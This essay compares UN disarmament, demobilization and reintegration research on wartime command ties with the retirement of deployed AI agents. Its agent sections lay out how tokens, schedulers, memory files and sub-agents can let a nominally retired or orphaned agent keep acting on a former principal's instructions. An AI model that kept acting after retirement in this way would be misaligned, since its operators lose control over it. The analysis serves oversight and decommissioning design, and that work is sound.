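# Formal discharge and command ties: what demobilized combatants can teach about retiring AI agents

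## Demobilization, and the parts of an AI agent

Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) helps fighters hand in their weapons, leave their units and settle into civilian life, most often after a peace agreement. The Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR (2019), which brings together the UN bodies active in the field, treats DDR as an integral part of consolidating peace and not only as a sequence of technical programmes. The first UN operation with a DDR mandate was the observer group in Central America in 1989, according to *Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR)*, an overview from ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. Over the past 35 years, the UN has supported DDR in more than 30 countries and included it in more than 20 peace operations.

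Every such programme has a moment when a person's official status changes from combatant to civilian. An AI agent is a software system in which a trained model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database or placing an order, and other software carries them out. Its retirement is a comparable moment: when an organisation no longer wants an agent, staff withdraw the agent's access, stop it and record it as retired. Both are discharges, meaning formal acts that change an official status. A discharge may or may not also end the command tie, which is any relation through which a commander, or the principal on whose authority an AI agent acts, can still get a former subordinate to act. UN practitioners have written for years about the gap between discharging human fighters and ending their command ties.

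### The three stages

The UN's official definitions of the three stages come from a note on peacekeeping financing that the Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in May 2005. The United Nations' *IDDRS 1.10 Introduction To The IDDRS* defines disarmament as collecting, documenting, controlling and disposing of weapons and ammunition held by combatants and often by civilians. Demobilization comes second and takes people out of the armed group. Reintegration is the long third stage, in which they find a livelihood and a place in a community.

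The first two stages take a few weeks, according to ZIF. Reintegration has no fixed end, and programmes that support it usually run for at least three years. The United Nations' *Reintegration*, a guidance module of September 2022, acknowledges that no programme can match the length or depth of the process. In peacekeeping missions, the UN's assessed budget pays for disarmament, demobilization and up to a year of transitional help, while reintegration depends on national budgets and voluntary contributions.

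### What demobilization consists of

The UN publishes its working guidance on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) as a series of numbered modules, the Integrated DDR Standards. Under the current definition, in Module 4.20, *Demobilization* (February 2021), members of armed forces and groups separate "from military command and control structures" and make a "transition to civilian status". Demobilization also "officially certifies an individual's change of status", and a person formally becomes a civilian on receiving the document that confirms the change. An older UN definition, which still appears in *Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR)*, a page from the UN's Middle East peace office (UNSCO), opens with the "formal and controlled discharge of active combatants". The 2021 definition still includes discharge, as the first stage of demobilization, but begins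 with separation from command.

Demobilization involves both a change of status and separation from a command structure. An official can complete the change of status in an afternoon by printing a card. Separation depends on how the combatant and others in the command structure deal with each other, so a signature cannot bring it about.

The process begins with screening. Officials check that each person who reports is eligible, and they test claims of membership with questions an outsider would struggle to answer, such as where particular battles took place, where the group had its bases and who its senior members were. Screening also catches people who try to go through twice and civilians who never belonged to the group. Some commanders recruit civilians just before a programme opens, to provide benefits to their followers or to take a cut for themselves, so the United Nations suggests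 a cut-off date and a published ceiling on numbers. People are ineligible if there is clear reason to suspect them of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide or terrorist offences.

Staff then register each person, entering their name, age, sex and contact details in a database, with a fingerprint, face or iris scan where possible. The participant signs a form agreeing to hand over all weapons and renounce military status. Participants then have health checks, briefings and an interview about their skills and plans before they receive a discharge document, typically a photo card that nobody else can use. They have to show the card to claim later benefits. It should leave out the name of their former group to avoid inviting discrimination. This process may take a day or two at a temporary site, and should take between a week and a month in a purpose-built camp. The last part of demobilization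 is reinsertion, which provides cash, vouchers, goods or paid public works for up to 12 months.

No step in this sequence tests whether a commander can still call on the person who has just received a card. Some measures in the guidance are relevant, however. Counselling should be confidential where possible, to prevent peer pressure, and monitors should look at how ex-combatants behave as well as how many have passed through the programme. Temporary sites also have the advantage over camps of not reproducing the power structures of military life.

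The guidance nevertheless describes commanders' influence both before and after discharge. DDR is voluntary in principle, but members of an organised hierarchy may report to a site because a commander ordered them to, so they can be obeying a commander even as they take the step meant to end the command relation. Later, former commanders may try to confiscate reinsertion payments, which is one reason the United Nations recommends discreet transfers by mobile phone. Groups that are still fighting may approach a site to retrieve former members, or trace them at home and force them back.

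Some of the same relationships also help people. The United Nations lists the loss of military community and friendships among the hardships of leaving, and it supports public works schemes partly because they briefly preserve ex-combatants' support networks, which makes the change less abrupt.

### The UN observation on command structures

The UN's plainest statement about the command half of the definition predates the definition. In the May 2014 edition of module 4.30, on reintegration, the United Nations named the breakdown of armed groups' command structures as an aim of demobilization and added that experience had shown this to be "difficult to achieve, quantify, qualify or monitor" (section 6.3, "Focus on command structures"). Hierarchies wear away with time, but "informal networks and associations based upon loyalties and shared experiences" may last "long into the post-conflict period".

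By the UN's own account, the hierarchy that carries orders does erode, so the passage does not show that discharge leaves command ties intact. A looser network may last among people who trust one another because they went through a war together. A comrade from the old unit can pass on a call to arms or news of a job. The UN says only that these networks may survive, and the section gives no figures for how often they do or how often anyone uses them to raise fighters again.

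If a programme cannot monitor command structures, its managers cannot report whether those structures still exist. The passage supports the more modest conclusion that a certificate of discharge is poor evidence of separation from command. Only field studies of particular wars can show how often ties outlast discharge.

The remedies the United Nations proposed in 2014 fit this modest reading. They aimed more to give the old command structure a new use than to scatter former fighters. Mid-level commanders might get help preparing for public office, redundancy pay based on years of service, or advice on investing and expanding a family business. These "commander incentive programmes" could help turn a command structure into a political party, a cooperative or a credit union. The UN wanted to give each commander something to gain from peace, so that he would be less likely to become a "spoiler",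 its term for someone who obstructs the process.

Veterans' associations had to be treated with "extreme caution", because long membership might keep people identifying as ex-combatants. But the associations could also give early warning of discontent. Above all, individuals had to be free not to join.

### What the 2022 revision says

The September 2022 edition of module 4.30 no longer lists a section on command structures in its table of contents, and the sentences about eroding hierarchies and lasting networks are gone. A shorter passage remains in the body as subsection 6.3.3, "Focus on mid-level commanders", which recommends nearly the same help with public appointments, redundancy pay and business. In 2014 this help was meant to break command structures and to prevent mid-level commanders from becoming spoilers; in 2022 only the second aim remains. The United Nations now also asks for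 a prior assessment of what these commanders need and what might drive them to obstruct.

The United Nations discusses ex-combatants' networks under social support. Associations that mix former fighters with other residents can build trust, and members' dues can cover a funeral, a medical bill or school fees. Keeping ex-combatants together risks remobilization, the return of discharged fighters to organised violence, usually through former commanders or comrades. But "remobilization depends on more than mere togetherness", the United Nations writes. It also depends on the character of the armed group, the political context and whether elites act as recruiters. Practitioners should weigh that risk against the networks' social, political and economic benefits. The United Nations cites Nikkie Wiegink's 2015 study of former fighters of Renamo, the Mozambican rebel movement turned opposition party.

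Other parts of the revision still describe commanders as a hazard. Leaders of former armed groups may "tax" the economic assistance that their old members receive, and commanders often exclude women from individual support. Where several groups are active, a person may take part in a programme and then rejoin the old group or enlist in another.

The revision contains no finding that command structures have become easier to break. The 2021 definition of demobilization still includes separation from them, but the 2014 warning no longer accompanies that aim. The view of the networks changed more. In 2014 they were treated mainly as a remnant of the war that programmes should manage with suspicion. By 2022 they were treated as a resource that carried some risk, depending on who was trying to recruit.

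### The parts of a deployed agent

A fighter who leaves an armed group takes their skills, habits, loyalties and phone numbers with them. The corresponding parts of an AI agent are stored in different places, often controlled by different organisations, and each can outlast the others.

For example, a company that makes industrial pumps might have a purchasing agent that belongs to one employee, a buyer who set it up to keep the factory stocked with spare parts. The agent starts and instructs two other agents, called sub-agents. One collects quotations from suppliers, and the other matches invoices to orders and releases payment. A nightly job starts the purchasing agent at two in the morning. A memory file holds notes from earlier runs, including a list of suppliers who deliver late and the buyer's standing instruction to reorder seals from one particular firm, up to €2,000 at a time, without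 asking.

At two o'clock a scheduler, an ordinary program that launches other programs at set times, starts the software that runs the agent. Developers often call this software a harness or scaffold. The harness combines the buyer's general instructions, the memory file and the date into a text called the context, which it sends to a language model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. In this example the weights are stored on the servers of the AI company that developed the model, and thousands of other customers use the same weights.

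The model returns more text, which may include a request to use a tool. Tools are functions that the software makes available, such as looking up stock levels or placing an order. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request. The weights stay the same throughout, so files and databases hold everything the agent carries over from one night to the next.

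To place an order, the purchasing agent needs a credential as well as a tool. A credential is data proving that its holder may act, and the company's ordering system accepts orders only with one. The purchasing agent's credential is a token issued on the buyer's authority. When the agent starts the quotation sub-agent, it gives it part of its own authority, which is called delegation, and the sub-agent receives a separate token for the supplier portals. The invoice sub-agent has a third token, for the payment system. The buyer, who acts for the company, is the purchasing agent's principal, and the purchasing agent is the immediate principal of both sub-agents.

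When the work is finished, the software adds a few lines to the memory file and the process ends. The process and its context make up an instance, which is one running copy of the agent. Three instances may be running at a quarter past two, when both sub-agents are busy. At noon, when no instance is running, the purchasing agent consists of an entry in a scheduler, a file, some installed software, several valid tokens, and model weights that someone else owns.

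### What each act of retirement touches

Suppose the company decides to retire the agent. An IT department could reasonably call any of the acts below "retiring the agent", and each changes a different part of it.

| Act | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the agent "retired" in the company's register | The record of its status | Every working part |
| Revoking the ordering token, that is, withdrawing it before it expires | One credential | The sub-agents' tokens, the nightly job, the memory file |
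| Stopping the running instance | One process and its context | The nightly job, which starts a new instance at two o'clock |
| Deleting the nightly job | The schedule | Any instance already running, all tokens, the memory file |
| Deleting the memory file | The stored notes | Backup copies, and notes already in a running instance's context |
| Uninstalling the agent's software | The harness and its tools | Valid tokens, which other software could use |
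| Deprovisioning the agent, that is, permanently removing its identity and all its entitlements | The identity and every credential recorded under it | Credentials recorded under another name, the memory file |
| Switching to a different model | Which weights the agent uses | Everything else, including the old weights on the developer's servers |
| Closing the buyer's account | The principal's own access | Any token that does not depend on that account |

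The register entry is the closest equivalent here to a demobilization card. It certifies a new status but does not stop any activity by itself. Revoking the ordering token is more like disarmament, because it removes one means of acting and leaves the rest of the arrangement in place. No single item in the table corresponds to the other half of the UN definition, separation from command. To achieve that, the company would have to cut every route by which the buyer's past instructions can still produce an order or a payment, including the schedule, the sub-agents, the memory file and the token.

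The effect of these actions also depends on timing. If an administrator stops all running instances at noon, when none are running, the command succeeds but changes nothing. If the administrator deletes the memory file at a quarter past two, the instance already at work still has the notes in its context and can order seals based on them.

The weights are a special case because an ordinary retirement does not change them. The company could not change them even if it wanted to, since they are on another firm's servers and other customers are using them. Any tendency that training has put into the weights will therefore be present in the next agent the company builds on the same model.

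The situation in the last row of the table can arise without anyone deciding to retire the agent. The buyer resigns, and the company closes the buyer's account on the final day. If the ordering token was issued to the agent itself, the token stays valid and the nightly job keeps running. The purchasing agent is then an orphaned agent, meaning that it can still act but no accountable person owns it. At two the next morning, it will read the former buyer's standing instruction about seals in the memory file and place an order.

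## What a command tie is

Whether the former buyer's standing instruction about seals amounts to a command tie depends on what exactly the term covers.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined "imperative control" (*Herrschaft*) as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Control in this sense is a matter of degree and varies with the order. For example, a former commander might get a truckload of men to attend an election rally but fail to get any of them to carry a rifle. In the book's chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, Weber adds that this kind of control excludes many forms of power and influence, and that motives for obeying range from simple habit to rational calculation of advantage.

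A command tie exists between a commander and a former subordinate to the extent that the commander can still get the subordinate to do something by telling him to. The instruction has to reach the subordinate, and he needs some reason to carry it out. The reason may be the commander's formal authority, the commander's control of resources the subordinate needs, loyalty or a shared identity, or trained habit. These four reasons and the channel of communication are the tie's five components. Once an instruction has arrived, a single reason can be enough, so a discharge that removes one reason may leave the tie working.

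The tie is separate from a person's official status. A deserter is officially a soldier until the army strikes him off, even though no officer can reach him, and a discharged civilian may be on his old commander's payroll. The tie also differs from membership, since a movement can have members who have never taken an order from anyone in it, and from friendship, which is mutual and puts neither friend in charge. The ability to act is separate too. A marksman living alone may shoot as well as ever, but his skill does not show whose order he would follow to pick up a gun.

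### The five components

Formal authority is the right to give orders that comes with a rank or office, usually backed by official punishments. An institution creates this right by declaration and can end it the same way, by disbanding the unit or discharging its members. After discharge, a former captain is a private citizen, and a former soldier who refuses his demands is not disobeying an order. But the official who signs the discharge certificate does not control who pays the former soldier's rent, whom he phones or whom he trusts.

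Control of resources produces obedience because the subordinate needs what the commander supplies, such as wages, food, a place to sleep or access to a mine. Physical safety is also a resource, since a commander who can protect a man or have him beaten controls something he needs, whether or not the commander has an army. This component ends when the commander loses the resource or the subordinate finds another source. Reinsertion payments can be that other source, unless the commander confiscates them.

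The channel is whatever carries instructions. Shesterinina (2025) examined it in *Disaggregating Rebellion* through life-history interviews with 14 former mid-level commanders of the FARC-EP, the Colombian guerrilla organisation that signed a peace agreement in 2016. These "middle managers" passed orders down and reported back up. In organisations of this kind, the top leaders have no direct connection to ordinary fighters. The mid-level commanders also saw to their units' basic necessities, kept discipline and helped solve problems, so one person could hold several components of a tie at once.

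An arrest, a move to another region or a new phone number can break a channel, and one call can restore it. But breaking the channel does not cancel instructions that have already arrived. If a commander told his men, before they dispersed, to meet at a certain bridge if the peace talks failed, he does not have to call them when the talks fail. The buyer's instruction about seals works the same way. The buyer can no longer change or withdraw it because the account is closed, but the agent received it long ago, so a command tie remains for that one standing order.

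Loyalty may fade with distance, or a commander may destroy it by cheating his men, but no official can end it by decree. The sociologist Charles Moskos saw it fade quickly among US soldiers in South Vietnam, where he lived with combat squads in 1965 and 1967. He reports in *The sociology of combat* (1972) that men who had gone home and their old squads seldom wrote to each other, despite earlier talk of lifelong friendship. He concluded that much of their solidarity had been a practical way of staying alive. Those soldiers served individual twelve-month tours, which kept breaking up the squads, so the finding may not apply to insurgents who spent years together.

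Trained habit is close to what Weber called discipline, the probability that people will obey promptly and automatically because they are used to doing so. In *Sociology and the Military Establishment*, Janowitz describes how recruits learn behaviour they must perform whatever their personal preferences. Habits weaken through disuse or retraining, and a fighter who spends a week in a demobilization camp gets little of either before he receives his card. By Janowitz's account, even a career officer needs extensive retraining to move from leading troops in combat to running an organisation.

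### What holds small units together

*Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (Shils and Janowitz, 1948), the best-known study of loyalty in small units, examines why German soldiers kept fighting late in the war. It draws on interviews and opinion polls of prisoners of war. Political conviction explained little outside a committed Nazi minority. Of 53 actual and potential deserters in the Mediterranean theatre, only one gave political reasons.

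Shils and Janowitz's answer was the primary group, the small circle of people a soldier lived and fought alongside. He kept fighting as long as this group and the formations supporting it met his bodily needs, gave him affection, esteem and a sense of power, and regulated his relations with authority. The group therefore gave him supplies and a place under officers he knew, as well as friendship.

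Their polls suggest that loyalty to a distant leader may depend on these close relations. In all but two of the monthly samples from D-Day to January 1945, more than 60 per cent of prisoners expressed confidence in Hitler. The figure fell to 30 per cent when the army began to break up. Shils and Janowitz linked the decline to the collapse of comradeship and of subordination to junior officers. But military defeat and mortal danger came at the same time, and the polls cannot separate their effects from those of the collapse.

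Later archival research weakened this explanation. Kenny (2011), in *Organizational Weapons*, cites work by Bartov and Rush showing that heavy losses and hastily assembled divisions had left primary groups very weak by the second half of 1944, yet the army fought on. Rush attributes this to terror from above. The German military executed between 13,000 and 30,000 soldiers for desertion or dishonourable behaviour. Kenny accepts that discipline mattered, but thinks it worked more by building a culture of obedience than by changing each soldier's calculation of risk. That would make obedience more like a trained habit than a response to threats.

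Solidarity can also work against commanders. Kenny cites Bearman's research on the American Civil War, which found that Confederate units with stronger internal solidarity were more likely to desert as a group. In the US Army in Vietnam, solidarity within small units was often high even as the wider organisation broke down. Between 1970 and 1972 there were 363 cases of assault on a senior officer with an explosive device. Close-knit groups are good at acting together, but not necessarily for their commanders' purposes, so comradeship becomes part of a command tie only when someone can direct it.

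### A chain of command or a militarised network

In a chain of command, orders pass down through ranked positions. The anthropologist Danny Hoffman found that this poorly describes the Kamajors, militias that fought in Sierra Leone's civil war. Hoffman's fieldwork spanned seven years and included living with combatants in a ruined Freetown hotel and travelling with militia units, according to the School for Advanced Research's *Daniel J. Hoffman*.

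At the Special Court for Sierra Leone, the responsibility of militia leaders for war crimes depended partly on whether they had commanded the men who committed them. The prosecution relied on a British officer who saw the Kamajor militia as comparable to a Western armed force. Hoffman, who appeared as an expert for the defence, argues in *The meaning of a militia* (2007) against treating the Kamajors as a military organisation with a system of command and control. He describes them as "the militarization of a web of social relations".

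In a military organisation, authority comes with the post. If a captain dies, the soldiers obey whoever replaces him. In a militarised network, authority belongs to a person whom others already depend on. Before the war, a local patron might have found a young man work and lent his family money. During the war, the same patron gives him a gun and tells him where to fight. Hoffman writes that everyday patronage networks had "simply become militarised" and that ex-combatants still depended on their commanders after disarmament.

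Discharge has no formal tie to cut in such a network, because the patron's power never came from a post. The young man may have a valid discharge certificate and still owe the patron money, depend on him for his next job and belong to the same extended family. Disarmament can remove the weapons the war added, but the relationship is older than the war. Its survival is therefore not evidence that a wartime command structure has survived, even if the patron could use the relationship to raise fighters again.

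Hoffman's account is based on long fieldwork, but it concerns one militia, and Hoffman also presented it in a trial where the absence of a chain of command would have helped the accused. Many armed groups fall between the two types. Shesterinina places the FARC-EP near the hierarchical end, but even there "mid-level commander" was not a formal rank. A peace agreement could abolish the posts that unit leaders held, but not the standing they had gained by advising their fighters and sorting out their problems.

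### Hard cases

If a former commander's men come only when he pays them, he still has a command tie, but a narrow one that lasts only as long as the money. If they would do the same work for any employer at the same wage, the tie owes nothing to the war or to his old rank. Käihkö's *Once a combatant, always a combatant* makes a similar argument about poverty and mobilisation in Liberia. The money may not even be the commander's. Shesterinina notes that few former mid-level commanders have resources of their own. Political elites may supply the funds while former commanders supply the contacts and leadership, in which case stopping the funds could end the tie without anyone having to separate the commander from his men.

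Comrades who meet every week, lend each other money and take orders from nobody have no command tie, but they can still draw each other into violence or crime. *Wartime ties and the social logic of crime* (Daly, Paler and Samii, 2020), a study of Colombian ex-combatants, found that vertical ties to former commanders and horizontal ties to fellow ex-combatants were both powerful drivers of crime. Its evidence suggests that these ties spread criminal skills and norms that favour crime. *Peer effects and recidivism*, which uses data on more than 16,000 former Colombian paramilitaries, also found that an ex-combatant's criminal activity rises with that of his wartime peers. Because these effects don't require orders, a rise in crime after demobilization is weak evidence of surviving command, although a network of comrades does give a returning commander a ready way to reach former fighters and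 goodwill to draw on.

A fighter may join a new group and obey its commander out of habit, even though his old commander can no longer get him to do anything. His tie to the old commander has ended, but he is still ready to obey whoever is in command. Habit supports a tie to a particular commander only if something, such as a familiar voice or uniform, directs it towards that person. A discharge can therefore completely end a fighter's tie to one commander and still leave him easy for the next one to use.

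### Candidate counterparts in an AI agent

The table below pairs each component with a possible counterpart in an AI agent. For each pairing, the table gives an example from the pump company and an observation that would support it. The pairings are hypotheses, and similar wording is not enough to establish them. Even formal authority may behave differently in software, since marking an agent "retired" does not cancel its token.

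| Component of a command tie | Candidate counterpart | Example from the purchasing agent | Observation that would support the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Permissions and credentials | The ordering token issued on the buyer's authority | A service still accepts the credential after the agent's retirement |
| Control of needed resources | Compute and funds | The company's spending on servers and access to the model | A former principal can keep the agent running by continuing to pay |
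| Working channel of communication | Queues, schedules and messages | The nightly job, and the standing instruction it delivers from the memory file | An instruction given before retirement produces an action afterwards |
| Loyalty or shared identity | A trained preference for one principal | None known; thousands of other customers use the same weights | The model favours one principal even when nothing in its context or permissions tells it to |
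| Trained habit | Other trained behaviour | Any tendency to follow instructions in the context, whoever wrote them | The same behaviour appears in a new agent built on the same weights |

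## How far wartime ties outlast discharge

In 2013, ten years after Liberia's second civil war ended, a UN panel of experts described former combatants living in semi-organised groups outside state control, often still under their wartime "generals". The panel wrote that these generals and their fighters "were never completely demobilized or reintegrated", and warned that anyone with enough money could quickly recruit them as mercenaries.

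According to the panel, the generals kept their position mainly by finding work for men who had few ways to earn money apart from illegal mining, hunting and the drug trade. That kind of control isn't evidence that the old ranks still mattered. A man who works for his former commander may be obeying him or may just need a job, and much of the research on ex-combatants is an attempt to tell which.

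### Liberia's generals and their men

Themnér and Karlén (2020) asked why ex-combatants' networks often survive programmes meant mainly to dissolve them. They compared two networks in Liberia using social network analysis, which maps who has contact with whom. In Themnér's research, such a network consists of a former commander and the former subordinates he still meets regularly.

They argue that these networks are stronger when the former commander has weak links to the elites who hand out jobs and money. A well-connected commander can support his men himself, but men whose commander has little to offer must rely on each other, so they build denser ties.

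If so, a strong network can be a sign of a weak commander. Daily contact among thirty veterans, including a former general, does not show that the general could get the others to do anything. Two networks can illustrate the mechanism, but they cannot show how common it is.

Käihkö doubts that Liberia's armed groups had much of a command structure to preserve. Drawing on ethnographic work with people who fought between 1999 and 2003, Käihkö describes groups that leaders put together in haste. A core unit was probably a commander and about a dozen bodyguards, with no equivalent of a regular army's sergeants. Many fighters moved from one commander to another or spent long periods away from the front. Some had been forced to join, or had joined to protect their families from abuse. Close personal bonds existed mainly between commanders and their bodyguards, who were often children.

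The post-war networks also bear little resemblance to surviving chains of command. Several researchers found that they included people from rival factions and people who had never fought. Käihkö calls them survival groups, which exist mainly to help their members get by, much as families, neighbours and congregations do for other poor Liberians. In 2012 many former commanders mixed mostly with each other and kept their distance from their old fighters, who complained bitterly. Commanders who boasted that they could mobilise large numbers sometimes admitted that anyone with a steady job would have no reason to come.

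Käihkö's main complaint is that scholars who write of lingering chains of command rarely describe the wartime chain, so readers cannot tell whether it has lingered. Hoffman argued that ex-combatants in Sierra Leone still depended on their commanders, but also observed, two years after the war, that none of the factions had kept even its modest wartime coherence.

Käihkö argues that the case for lasting command is weak, but does not show that command has disappeared. He accepts that some Liberians still associate with their former commanders, and that working with those commanders' networks may make sense just after a war. Part of the disagreement may be about dates, since a tie that was real in 2005 could have faded by 2013.

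### The call to fight in Côte d'Ivoire

A war in neighboring Côte d'Ivoire tested the UN panel's warning. After a disputed presidential election there in late 2010, supporters of both Laurent Gbagbo and Alassane Ouattara recruited Liberians to fight. Recruitment roughly followed the factions of Liberia's own war, and former commanders acted as recruiters, which supports the view that wartime contacts still mattered seven years after that war ended.

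But the commanders had poor control over the recruits. Several commanders kept the money they had received to raise fighters. Käihkö's informants described a former rebel commander known as "Saddam", whose men killed him on the way back to Liberia after he failed to pay them. He had not known these men in earlier wars. Young people with no record as combatants had also crossed the border to fight.

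A later call to fight, in 2012 and 2013, attracted very few people. Liberia still had plenty of poor young men and former commanders in 2012, but Gbagbo had lost and Ouattara was gaining international support, so a recruit had little prospect of being on the winning side and getting a government job afterwards. Those who did fight had close connections to Gbagbo's government, and most of the Liberians among them had stayed in Côte d'Ivoire instead of going home to fight in 2003.

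In 2008, Bøås and Hatløy asked 466 former combatants what they would do if war returned to Liberia. Two said they would join an armed group, and ten said they would try to join the army or police. The answers may understate willingness to fight, since people may hide it and a real recruiter might offer money. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that former combatants were waiting for orders to fight again.

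### Renamo veterans in Maringue

In Mozambique, a disarmament, demobilization and reintegration programme that ran from 1992 to 1994 supposedly ended the command structure of the rebel movement Renamo. In *Former Military Networks a Threat to Peace?*, Wiegink (2015) draws on ethnographic fieldwork in Maringue, where Renamo had its wartime headquarters. Long after the programme ended, former fighters there still spent most of their time with their "colleagues of the trenches" and depended on Renamo politicians and former commanders.

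These relationships were built on friendship, marriage and patronage as well as military service, and they gave veterans physical safety, economic opportunities and a sense of belonging. The programme removed the formal authority, but veterans still had these other reasons to stay close to the people they had served with. Wiegink concludes that attempts to dismantle a command structure often fail because ex-combatants may find the ties worth keeping.

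Renamo took up arms again after 22 years of relative stability. The surviving network may well have made fighting easier to organise, but it had also existed through the peaceful years, so its survival alone cannot explain why violence returned when it did.

Maringue is also where one would most expect the old ties to last, because it remained a Renamo stronghold after the war and veterans there lived among many others from the same side. The fieldwork shows how a network can stay central to people's lives for two decades, but not what happened to Renamo fighters who settled where they knew nobody from the war.

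### Where a group recruits

Daly (2011) argues in *Bankruptcy, Guns or Campaigns* that geography is the main reason some Colombian paramilitary groups outlived their disarmament between 2003 and 2006 while others dissolved. A local group recruits most of its fighters in the communities where it operates. When it disarms, they stay there, close to one another and to civilians who know them. A non-local group recruits in scattered places and sends people to fight far from home. After the war, its members go home or move elsewhere, and the group can no longer act together.

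Daly introduces the theory with three former paramilitaries, whose names are changed. Camilo came from the coastal region of Sucre and fought in the Catatumbo bloc, about 800 kilometres away near the Venezuelan border. When the bloc's 1,434 fighters disarmed in December 2004, most dispersed to their home regions. Camilo moved to Bogotá and had no further contact with his comrades.

Juan had grown up in the Medellín neighbourhood where he fought, and he stayed there. His group became a powerful organisation that did social work and held several local government posts. All 4,000 of his fellow ex-combatants joined it.

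Felipe disarmed with the Élmer Cárdenas bloc near Panama and went to work on a palm plantation run by its civilian successor. He held on to his radio and kept reporting daily to his former commander, "El Gato", who gave him guidance, employment and protection. Two years later, when a rearmed group moved in on the area, El Gato called him back to fight, and he went.

Discharge had plainly failed to end Felipe's tie to El Gato, who could still reach him, controlled resources and gave an order that Felipe obeyed. But Felipe had changed sides before, and his loyalty to El Gato had begun with a need for protection. After demobilizing from a guerrilla group, the EPL, he had joined its paramilitary enemies because he feared for his life.

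Juan's group also lasted, but it turned to politics and social work. Daly attributes the return to war to the balance of power between neighbouring groups. Demobilization destroys non-local groups but leaves local ones largely intact, which upsets earlier bargains over territory. Neighbouring groups then struggle to judge each other's strength, and fighting becomes likely. If all the groups in an area keep their relative strength, they tend to demilitarise over time.

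On this theory, the danger comes mainly from wartime ties surviving in some armed groups and not in others. The Catatumbo bloc is the clearest example. Its members scattered, which is the aim of a programme for breaking command ties, and rearmed paramilitaries, mafias and drug traffickers then fought over the territory it had left.

Daly's evidence includes groups that disappeared, an advantage over fieldwork in a surviving network. To compare three regions, Daly spent fourteen months in the field and interviewed more than 200 ex-combatants, civilians and victims. A statistical analysis then covered 1,040 pairs of armed groups and municipalities, using data that included surveys of 31,472 former paramilitaries. Recruitment patterns were not randomly assigned, though, and a commander who could recruit among his neighbours may have been more popular to begin with. Daly later published the research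 as a book and applied the theory beyond Colombia.

Links between groups may matter too. In *Network Structure of Insurgent Groups and the Success of DDR Processes*, Cardenas, Gleditsch and Guevara mapped 39 paramilitary blocs, linking any two that had operated in the same Colombian department (an administrative region). Of the 15 blocs that were isolated or in small clusters, 12 (80 per cent) remilitarised, compared with 8 of the 24 (a third) in the main cluster. They infer that blocs in a tighter network can supervise one another and hold each other to an agreement.

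The gap is large, but the map shows only roughly which blocs talked to each other, because it assumes that blocs in the same department coordinated. Isolated blocs may also have had better access to drug money, which Cardenas and colleagues expected to raise the risk of remilitarisation. Their list of remilitarised blocs, which comes from Daly's data, also includes Catatumbo. If most of Catatumbo's old members had dispersed, "remilitarised" can hardly always mean that a commander called back his former fighters.

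### Wartime ties and crime

Most ex-combatants who break the law do not return to war. Before Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, Daly, Paler and Samii described in Good Authority their survey of crime among ex-combatants. In 2013 and 2014 they questioned 1,158 former paramilitaries and guerrillas in 47 municipalities, chosen at random from people in and out of prison. Respondents filled in the sensitive questions themselves. The attorney general's records suggested that 11 per cent of ex-combatants had been involved in crime, but adding the survey answers raised the figure to 24 per cent.

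Fundación Ideas para la Paz, the think tank that coordinated the research, gave more detailed results in *Retorno a la legalidad o reincidencia de excombatientes en Colombia* (2014). Criminal groups had tried to recruit 46 per cent of ex-combatants, and 10 per cent had been tempted to accept. People with ties to former comrades were more likely to have committed crimes, to sympathise with crime and to be vulnerable to recruitment. Those with ties to former commanders were also more likely to have committed crimes and to be vulnerable to recruitment, but these ties had no statistically significant relation to sympathy for crime. That would make sense if commanders can get people to act without changing their opinions.

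The researchers also estimated how much reoffending would fall if nobody had such ties. Samii, Paler and Daly (2016), in *Retrospective Causal Inference with Machine Learning Ensembles*, explain the method. They compare the crime rate they observed with an estimate of the rate in a world where everyone lacks the tie:

effect of removing the tie = E[Y without the tie] − E[Y as observed]

Here Y is a measure of crime and E is its average over the whole population. The estimate of the first term uses ex-combatants who have no such tie and gives extra weight to those who otherwise resemble those with one. The weights come from a combination of five statistical and machine-learning methods.

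How much ending a tie would reduce crime depends on how common the tie is as well as how harmful. Suppose 40 per cent of ex-combatants see their old commander, and this contact raises their risk of committing a crime by 10 percentage points. Ending all such contact would then lower the overall rate among ex-combatants by 4 percentage points.

Fundación Ideas para la Paz ranked ten hypothetical changes in this way. Spending at least three years in the reintegration programme ranked first, having no network of ex-combatants second, and having no network of ex-commanders third. Removing either network lowered all three measures. Surprisingly, job training was associated with more reoffending, and Daly and colleagues later found no evidence that a lack of economic opportunity by itself predicted crime.

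These estimates rest on assumptions that are especially hard to accept for social ties. Samii and colleagues assume that one person's outcome does not depend on what happens to others, yet comrades are a concern because they influence each other. They also assume that they have measured everything that affects both ties and crime. A man who has gone back to crime has good reason to look up his old comrades, so researchers who survey both at once may mistake the effect for the cause.

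*Peer effects and recidivism* uses the price of gold to examine which way influence runs between wartime peers. When the world price rises, illegal mining becomes more profitable in municipalities that have illegal mines. A former paramilitary living elsewhere gains nothing directly, but some of his wartime peers may live near the mines. If his arrests rise when their opportunities improve, the most likely explanation is that their activity affected his.

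The study counted two people as wartime peers if they served in the same subunit, at the same rank, for at least a year. Between 2013 and 2016, an increase of one standard deviation in the average criminal activity of a man's wartime group raised his own arrests by 0.39 to 0.43, depending on the statistical model. These were arrests in the act, which depend less on police investigation than other arrests do. The effect was about 35 per cent smaller for people who had spent one year together than for those who had spent four or five. It did not appear in a placebo network of ex-combatants with no wartime connection.

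The peer effect came mainly from crimes that people commit in groups, such as extortion. When the count included all arrests for those crimes, the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. The peer effect is stronger evidence of influence than the survey provides, but it concerns people of equal rank, so it cannot confirm the claim in Good Authority that top and mid-ranking commanders lead the others into crime. In a separate survey for *Peer effects and recidivism*, ex-combatants reported weaker connections to their wartime peers than to family and close friends.

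Those other relationships can have the opposite effect. Research summarised in The Society Pages combined a survey of 1,485 former Colombian fighters with police records, and found less reoffending among those with strong family ties or children. More education was also associated with less crime, but Fundación Ideas para la Paz found the reverse. The Colombian findings on wartime ties have been more consistent than those on schooling or work.

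### Who can turn a network towards violence

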